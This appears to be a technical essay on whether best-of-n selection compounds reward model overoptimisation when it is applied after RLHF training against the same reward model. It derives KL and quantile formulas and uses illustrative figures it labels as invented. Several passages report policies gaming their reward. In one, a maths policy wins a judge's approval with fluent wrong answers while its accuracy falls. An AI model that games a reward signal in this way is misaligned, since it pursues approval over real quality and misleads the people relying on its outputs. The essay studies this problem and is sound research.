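# Whether optimising a policy for best-of-n deployment compounds reward model overoptimisation

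## Reward models, best-of-n selection and the question of compounding

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt, so in reinforcement learning it is called a policy and written π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is an answer. Developers can improve the answers users receive by training the policy, which changes its parameters so that better answers become more likely. They can also leave the parameters alone and spend more computation on each request, sampling several answers and returning only the best one. Both methods need a way to score answers, usually a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

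A developer can train a policy to score highly on a reward model, then use the same reward model to choose among the trained policy's samples. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers rarely deploy a trained model with plain sampling, and lists picking the best of several samples among the usual additions. Reward models make mistakes, however, and both stages favour high-scoring answers, even when the scores are undeserved. This raises the question of whether the mistakes do more damage when a developer combines the two stages, and whether training a policy specifically for this kind of selection adds to the damage.

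### Learning a reward from comparisons

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the standard recipe, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, developers teach a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). The resulting model serves as the reference policy. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they optimise the policy against the reward model's scores.

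The preference data consist of pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The label records only the preference, not the reason for it, so the reward model might learn to score any of the correct name, the greater length or the cautious tone.

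To turn such labels into a score, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a difference of 3 to about 95%. Developers typically build the reward model by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only relative rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary.

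The fitted score is a proxy reward. The developer wants the true reward, the actual quality of the answer, and the two can differ for several reasons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early application of RLHF at OpenAI, lists the reward model's limited capacity and its small set of training comparisons, which cover a narrow range of summaries. The labels are also noisy. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

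Some of the reward model's errors lean in one direction, which makes them more harmful than random noise. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the study's reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy optimised against this reward model can therefore gain some reward just by writing more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and that a model that predicts comparisons well can still guide training badly.

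Nobody can measure the true reward directly, and human labels are expensive, so many experiments use a gold reward model instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then score any policy with both the gold model and a proxy. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out the error that arises when the labels themselves don't capture what people intend.

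### Training against the reward

The training stage usually maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The objective for each prompt is then

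J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw while it was learning.

The objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read as a Bayesian update with the reference policy as prior and the reward as evidence:

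π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out line by line, takes little more than moving the reward inside the logarithm. The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

and only the last term depends on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π_β.

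Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, but one has a proxy reward one point higher. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other; with β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. For a given β, the multiplier depends only on the proxy reward, so an exploit (an answer with a high proxy reward and a low true reward) gets the same boost as an excellent answer with the same score.

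Real training only approximates this solution. Liu and colleagues describe the most widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as a practical way to do this in many small, restricted steps.

### Selecting with the reward

Best-of-n selection draws n independent answers from a policy, scores each, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without updating any parameters. Its effect is easiest to see after replacing raw scores with ranks.

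The reward quantile u of an answer is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, so an answer with u = 0.9 outscores nine in ten. Balashankar and colleagues call this the calibrated reward and count ties as half. Rescaling the reward model leaves u unchanged as long as it preserves the order of answers. If no two answers tie, which in theory requires a continuous range of answers, the quantile of a random draw from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1 for any reference policy and reward model.

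The distribution after selection follows in one step, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use to derive the whole best-of-n policy. The winner has a quantile of at most u only if all n samples do. Each sample satisfies this with probability u, and the samples are independent, so

P(quantile of the winner ≤ u) = uⁿ

The cumulative distribution at quantile u is u without selection and uⁿ with best-of-n selection. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u. The winner's mean quantile is n/(n+1).

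The KL divergence is now the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), taken over the winner's distribution. This splits into log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u for the largest of n uniform draws is −1/n, and therefore

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The winner's mean quantile is 16/17 ≈ 0.94, and the winner comes from the reference policy's top tenth about 81% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draw. Moving further from the reference policy takes many more samples, since each doubling of n eventually adds only about 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 in one experiment and reached roughly 10 nats.

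Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact for language models, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. After a few samples, best-of-n returns the better answer nearly every time, but even a policy that always returned it would be only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is exact for continuous distributions and close to exact when repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so for n = 16 and δ = one in a million it is below 0.0005 nats. Repeats should usually be unlikely for long free-form answers, but they are common for yes-or-no questions.

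Because the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n−1)·log u), best-of-n reproduces the exact solution of KL-regularised training for the reward log u, with β = 1/(n−1). Gui and colleagues (2024) found in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n sampling* that best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate against the reference policy that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence. But this win rate is measured with the reward used for selection, so where the reward model is wrong, best-of-n is just as efficient at selecting responses that the model overrates.

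What separates the stages is how they treat an extreme score. Best-of-n looks only at ranks, and since n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, no answer can become more than n times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this cap to show that selection can multiply the reward model's rate of misjudged pairs by n at most. KL-regularised training has no such cap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and scores 10 points above everything else, while all other answers score about the same. At β = 0.5 the exact training solution multiplies its weight by e²⁰, about 485 million, and produces it more than 99% of the time. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. (A real training run might never sample the exploit, in which case it could not reinforce it.)

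### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Reward model overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising and starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the same idea as a regime where increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation with human judges. Light optimisation improved their summaries, but heavy optimisation eventually produced summaries on which the reward model and labellers tended to disagree.

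A proxy can overstate quality without any such fall. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances that is half a point. The gap between the two rewards widens steadily, and yet the true reward never turns down. This is regressional Goodhart. A downturn needs something else, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart: optimisation pushes answers out of the range where the reward model learned its rules, and the rules stop holding. Longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, for instance, and the reward model goes on rewarding length well after it has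 ceased to help.

There is also a limit on how much true reward the preference data can support at all. Aouad and colleagues analyse an idealised setting in which true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all possible answers relevant. Any policy within K nats of the reference then gains at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

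The bound covers every way of using the comparisons, including stacked stages of optimisation. A second stage that reuses the reward model increases K but does not change M. Once K exceeds the data term, further divergence cannot raise the ceiling, whichever stage adds it. The bound therefore implies that the gains eventually stop, but it does not predict a decline.

### Three meanings of "compound"

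Applying best-of-n to a policy already optimised against a reward model could plausibly make overoptimisation worse. Suppose an exploit outscores every other answer, and training has raised its frequency from one answer in a million to one in a hundred. Best-of-16 would now return it about 15% of the time. But "the errors compound" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

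- **A wider gap.** The proxy reward overstates the true reward by more after both stages than after either alone. Regressional Goodhart is enough to cause this, and users may still be getting better answers.
- **A reversal.** Each stage alone would raise the true reward above the reference policy's, and yet adding selection to the trained policy lowers it. In mild cases the result is worse than the trained policy without selection; in severe cases it is worse than the reference policy.
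- **Excess harm.** The damage from both stages exceeds the sum of their separate damages. If each stage alone lowers the true reward, one can add up the losses. If each alone raises it, there are no losses to add, and the growth of the gap has to serve as the measure of harm.

The invented figures below show how these differ. The reference policy scores zero on both scales, and the last four rows are alternative outcomes of stacking.

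| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap | Kind of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Trained only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Best-of-n only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Stacked, outcome A | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Wider gap |
| Stacked, outcome B | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Wider gap, mild reversal |
| Stacked, outcome C | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Wider gap, excess harm |
| Stacked, outcome D | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 | All three |

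Outcome A is a practical success, even though the reward model has become less trustworthy. In outcome B, the developer should have skipped the selection step, although the gap has grown by less than the sum of the two separate gaps (0.65 against 0.7). In outcome C, the gap exceeds the sum, but selection was still worth doing.

Telling these apart requires measuring true reward on all four policies (reference, trained, selected and stacked). The scores must also share a scale, because a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxies before comparing them with the gold scores. KL divergence cannot replace these measurements. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise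 against using it to compare methods. Adding the nats from the two stages would therefore not show how much harm they do together. Testing an objective built for best-of-n also requires comparing the stacked version of the specially trained policy with the stacked version of an ordinarily trained one.

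## How far each stage overoptimises by itself

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation from training and from best-of-n separately, using the same kind of reward model, and fitted a curve to each. Their 2022 experiments are still the usual starting point for judging how far a developer can optimise at either stage, and later researchers have repeated the design with newer models.

### The synthetic experiment

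The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human-written answers to instructions. Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They tried two even smaller proxies but left them out because they did little better than chance.

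"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" ran the training stage with PPO and used no KL penalty except in one set of runs. It chose its best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before running the experiment with n = 60,000 (10 nats), so the formula's match at 10 nats was a prediction. It chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, but checked how well curves fitted at low KL extended to higher KL.

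The paper's appendix gives the best-of-n winners for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters. With n = 10 the winning answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 the winner was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Gold scores for individual questions rise and fall like this as n increases, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

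### The two curves

Both formulas use d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance. R is the average gold score relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score:

R_bon(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope of the gold score against d, before overoptimisation sets in, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which α falls below the proxy's slope to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

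This reading works less well for reinforcement learning at short distances. Below d = 1, log d is negative, so a larger β raises the predicted score, and at d = 0 the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula probably fails near the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The same method gives the reinforcement learning peak.

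| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL at that distance, as a multiple of KL at the peak | 4 | e² ≈ 7.4 |

The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so the numbers here are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or roughly n = 150. The gold score at that point is one standard deviation above the starting policy's. About two thirds of this gain would remain at n = 60,000, and it would fall to zero at 16 nats, or some 24 million samples. KL grows slowly with n, so a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three loses very little of the gain.

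### When the true reward never rises

The formulas describe a gold score that rises and then falls, but an imperfect proxy need not cause a fall, as the case of independent normal noise showed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on which behaviours the errors favour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the noise result beyond the normal distribution. Optimisation would not make answers worse if the errors were independent of true quality and very large errors were rare enough. The reward models examined in that paper did have such light tails, so it attributes the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to dependence between error and quality: the features that earn undeserved reward may themselves be undesirable.

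True reward can also fail to rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school-level maths problems. The reward came from another language model, which judged whether a solution was correct without seeing the reference answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, no average gain in accuracy on unseen problems exceeded 4 percentage points. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 9% over 150 training steps, while the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%. Many of the accepted wrong answers were fluent. One was correct until the end, where the policy gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

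Part of this failure may not be due to the judge. In a control run that used the same training recipe but rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, while the smaller policy's showed no detectable improvement. The smaller policy's lack of an early rise may therefore reflect a short training run or a weak model. These factors do not explain its steep fall under the weaker judges as well, because its accuracy in the control run ended close to where it began.

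A developer who adds best-of-n selection to a trained policy therefore cannot assume that the policy's true quality was still rising when training ended. Training may have left the policy no better at the task but very good at producing answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Selection with the same judge would then start from a pool that contains many of these answers.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies are harder to exploit. Under both methods, each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameter count reduces β by roughly the same amount. The best-of-n α also changes smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning a single α fits proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy comes entirely from a lower β. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert likewise says that the curves for larger proxies peak later and fall more gently, and that the downturn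 under reinforcement learning is much harsher for small proxies.

Under these formulas, reinforcement learning is more sensitive than best-of-n to a reduction in β. With the invented best-of-n values above, lowering β by a fifth moves the peak from 4 to about 6 nats and raises its height from 1 to 1.25. For reinforcement learning with invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the same reduction moves the peak from 55 to about 245 nats and raises its height from 1.5 to 2.5. An error of that size in estimating β would shift the predicted peak just as far, so I would put little trust in a peak extrapolated from short training runs.

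More preference data also helps, though Gao and colleagues did not find as clear a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on 8,000 distinct comparisons improved the gold score, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not.

Aouad and colleagues filled this gap in September 2026. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when random noise flipped a third of the labels. Over the range tested, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted practically as well, so the exact form of the growth is less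 certain than the finding that it is slow.

The same form fitted when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the exact solution of KL-regularised training, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt. They did not train any policies, so the result provides little evidence about how PPO behaves as it approaches that solution.

Validation performance may not reliably show in advance which reward model will hold up. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for it, but newer results count against this as a general rule. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing with judges that give their verdict as text, some after reasoning and others directly. The reasoning judges agreed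 more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak rating from that gold judge.

The ratings were Elo scores, which summarise wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501, below the 542 that a policy reached at the same step with an untrained version of the judge. With a direct judge of the same size, the peak was 961. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Here too, larger direct judges gave better results, even when they were bigger than the policy. Wang found the same trend within model families. Judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up fooled on about 98%, 82% and 37% of the smaller policy's wrong answers,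 after adjusting for the mistakes each judge made at the start.

There is less evidence on policy size. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result comes from only two policy sizes.

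Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their 1-billion-parameter policy began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was far more robust. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy is also its own reward model. A larger policy is therefore a larger proxy reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies are more robust.

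Rafailov and colleagues also tested the shape of the curve, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The difference between the two formulas may therefore be partly due to the particular 2022 experiments, and extrapolating either one far beyond its data is risky.

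### Why nats from the two stages do not add up

Lambert estimates from Gao and colleagues' plots that reinforcement learning uses roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL has nothing to do with reward, since a policy can drift towards different phrasing without changing either reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

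Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, so the rise in proxy score is a better guide to overoptimisation than the policy's KL from its starting point. Even then, reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later reaches a higher gold peak.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, with no measurable improvement in the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, they turned it off in their other experiments. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao, the first author, said that this result was sensitive to training settings and that the team was less confident in it than in the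 others. He guessed that penalised runs might exploit the proxy further during the extra steps they need to reach the same KL.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar outcome with newer models. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge exploited it to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. Lambert's textbook, however, claims that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. That may hold under some training settings, but Gao and colleagues' measurements count against relying on it. A penalty can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point during training, but a developer should not expect it to also make the policy safer for best-of-n selection.

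Adding the nats from the two stages fails even as arithmetic. Write π_t for the trained policy and π_s for the result of applying best-of-n to it. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(π_s ‖ π_ref) = KL(π_s ‖ π_t) + E_{π_s}[ log( π_t(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The first term is the KL from selection. The last term resembles the KL from training, but it averages over the selected answers instead of the trained policy's ordinary samples. It is normally larger than the training KL because training has raised the probability of high-scoring answers, which are the ones selection picks.

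Suppose proxy scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL-regularised training with a penalty weight of 1 shifts the mean to 1, which puts the trained policy at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the reference. Best-of-16 then moves 1.84 nats away from the trained policy. The two divergences sum to 2.34 nats, but the policy after both stages is about 4.1 nats from the reference.

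Even the correct total would not be enough to determine the gold score, because the score depends on how many of the nats came from each method. With the invented coefficients used earlier, the gold score would be 0.66 above the starting policy's after 10 nats of best-of-n, and 1.17 above it after 10 nats of reinforcement learning. Neither curve describes a policy that combines the two methods.

### A second round of optimisation

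Every starting policy in Gao and colleagues' study had received only supervised fine-tuning, so they never applied best-of-n to a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Using their best-of-n curve to estimate how selection affects such a policy is therefore an extrapolation.

The closest they came was a calculation for iterated RLHF, in which developers alternate between training the policy and fitting a new reward model to fresh comparisons. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold score is

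k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd·log k to the score. This gain comes entirely from the β term, so fresh reward models should reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. Stacking the two stages doesn't give this benefit if both use the same reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round restarted from the supervised policy. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

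Continuing from the previous round's policy went much worse. The average gold score did not get above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model kept learning from new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. Leogao also reported that entropy usually falls roughly linearly during reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can only choose among the answers a policy produces, so a trained policy may offer it a less varied choice than the supervised policies on which Gao and colleagues measured its effect.

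## What happens when selection follows training on the same reward

Gao and colleagues give separate curves for training and best-of-n. For one kind of training, though, the combined effect can be derived exactly in a line of algebra, which provides a baseline for judging whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes the combination safer or riskier.

### Sample counts multiply

Suppose training makes the policy's output distribution identical to that of best-of-m sampling from the reference policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) deliberately trains policies to imitate best-of-N in this way, so that one sample would be as good as the best of N. Balashankar and colleagues point out that KL-regularised training on the logarithm of the reward quantile has the same target, with β = 1/15 corresponding to m = 16.

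Let u be an answer's reward quantile under the reference policy. After this training, a sample has a quantile of at most u with probability uᵐ. Best-of-n selection from the trained policy raises this probability to the nth power:

P(quantile of the final answer ≤ u) = (uᵐ)ⁿ = uᵐⁿ

Training a policy to reproduce best-of-m exactly, then applying best-of-n with the same reward, gives the same distribution as best-of-mn from the reference policy. If m and n are both 16, the result is equivalent to best-of-256, although the developer draws only 16 samples per request. Sessa and colleagues note the case m = n and build an algorithm on it. They repeatedly train the policy to imitate best-of-2 sampling from its latest version, so ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024.

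Putting mn into the best-of-n formula for KL divergence gives log(mn) − 1 + 1/(mn). Subtracting the separate values for m and n leaves a small remainder:

KL(both stages) = KL(best-of-m) + KL(best-of-n) + (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n)

The last term is always below one nat. For m = n = 16, each stage alone contributes 1.84 nats and the last term adds 0.88, for a total of 4.55 nats.

The stacked policy is a best-of-mn policy, so Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve applies to it directly. For illustration, we can use the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3 (this β is the curve's coefficient, not the penalty weight).

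| | Equivalent best-of-n | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either stage alone | 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| Peak of the curve | about 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| Both stages | 256 | 4.55 | 0.77 |

Training and best-of-16 selection each stop short of the peak on their own, but together they overshoot it and end slightly lower than training alone. Best-of-3 would have taken the trained policy almost exactly to the peak. Selection improves on the trained policy up to n = 8 and gives worse results from n = 9. A developer who had measured the curve only on the reference policy would see best-of-16 fall safely before the peak and could easily miss the overshoot.

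Larger counts can produce a severe reversal. With m = n = 1,000 and the same coefficients, each stage alone gives a true reward of 0.66 and the two together give −0.26, which is worse than the reference policy. (The stacked policy is then 12.8 nats from the reference, beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached, so the curve's shape there is a guess.)

In this exact case, then, a large enough best-of-n from the reference policy would do the same damage as stacking. Stacking multiplies the amount of optimisation, and the n used at deployment greatly understates the total.

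### How ordinary training departs from the exact case

Most developers train on the raw reward, not on the logarithm of its quantile u. The exact solution then multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) instead of a power of u, so an answer in the top thousandth can get a far bigger boost than one in the top hundredth. Log u, by contrast, rises by 2.3 between the 1st and 10th percentiles but by only 0.1 between the 90th and 100th. Sessa and colleagues observe that best-of-N therefore mostly teaches a policy to avoid bad answers, and they conjecture that this makes it less prone to reward hacking than standard RLHF.

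For example, suppose proxy scores under the reference policy are normally distributed, and training on the raw reward moves the policy 1.84 nats of KL from the reference, the same as best-of-16. Training raises the average score by 1.92 standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. Applying best-of-16 to the trained policy adds another 1.77, for a total of 3.68. Best-of-256 from the reference policy would reach only about 2.83, and matching 3.68 would take roughly 5,000 samples. The combined KL is about 7.05 nats, 3.4 more than the sum of the two stages, so the one-nat limit on the extra term no longer holds either.

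The difference is larger for rare exploits. Training that copies best-of-16, followed by best-of-16 selection, can return a one-in-a-million exploit at most 256 times in a million. Training on the raw reward can raise the exploit's probability to one in a hundred, as in the earlier example, and best-of-16 then returns it about 15% of the time. With β = 1, an increase this large requires the exploit to score 9.2 points above every other answer, and it moves the policy only 0.08 nats from the reference. If the exploit's true reward is −10 and every other answer's is 0, training alone lowers the expected true reward by 0.1, selection alone lowers it by 0.00016, and the two together lower it by about 1.5, which is excess harm in the strict sense.

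*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes the general pattern. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so training doesn't strictly create new behaviour, but it can make behaviour likely enough to be sampled when the reference policy would practically never produce it. How often the trained policy produces an exploit then determines how often selection has one to choose.

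Other departures reduce compounding. If the trained policy gives nearly the same answer every time, 16 samples offer little more choice than one, and mn overstates the combined effect. If it gives only one answer per prompt, selection has no effect. Training may also fail to find the high-scoring answers that the exact solution would favour.

Even an algorithm designed to copy best-of-N only approximates it. In summarisation experiments, Sessa and colleagues estimated quantiles by comparing each answer with 16 samples per prompt. An answer that beats all 16 gets the highest possible estimate, whether it belongs in the top 3% or the top 0.1%. Training on these estimates therefore provides little information about how the very best answers rank against each other, and later selection depends mainly on that ranking.

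The algebra describes only proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also changes a policy in ways unrelated to reward. Two policies could therefore have the same distribution of proxy scores and still differ in true quality.

### A stack that keeps improving the answers

Combining the stages need not lower the true reward. Suppose an answer's true value V and the reward model's error E are independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward is V + E. With β = 1, KL-regularised training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(V + E), which is the product of exp(V) and exp(E). After rescaling, each factor moves the mean of its own variable from 0 to 1 without changing the spread. Training therefore raises the average true value and the average error by 1 each, so the average proxy reward rises by 2.

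Best-of-16 then picks a response whose proxy score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the trained policy's mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so this adds 2.50 points to the proxy score, half from true value and half from error.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-16 only | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
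| Trained, then best-of-16 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

After both training and best-of-n selection, the gap between the reward model's score and true quality equals the sum of the gaps each stage produces alone. The reward model therefore overstates quality more than it would after either stage alone, but combining the stages adds no further error, and users get better answers than either stage alone would give them.

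In their exact forms, training and best-of-n selection both reweight answers only by proxy score, so answers with the same score keep the relative proportions they had under the reference policy. Let g(s) be the average true reward of the reference policy's answers with score s. After either stage, or both, the expected true reward is the average of g(s) over the new distribution of scores. Best-of-n can only shift that distribution upward, so if g never decreases as s rises, adding selection to the trained policy cannot lower its expected true reward for any n.

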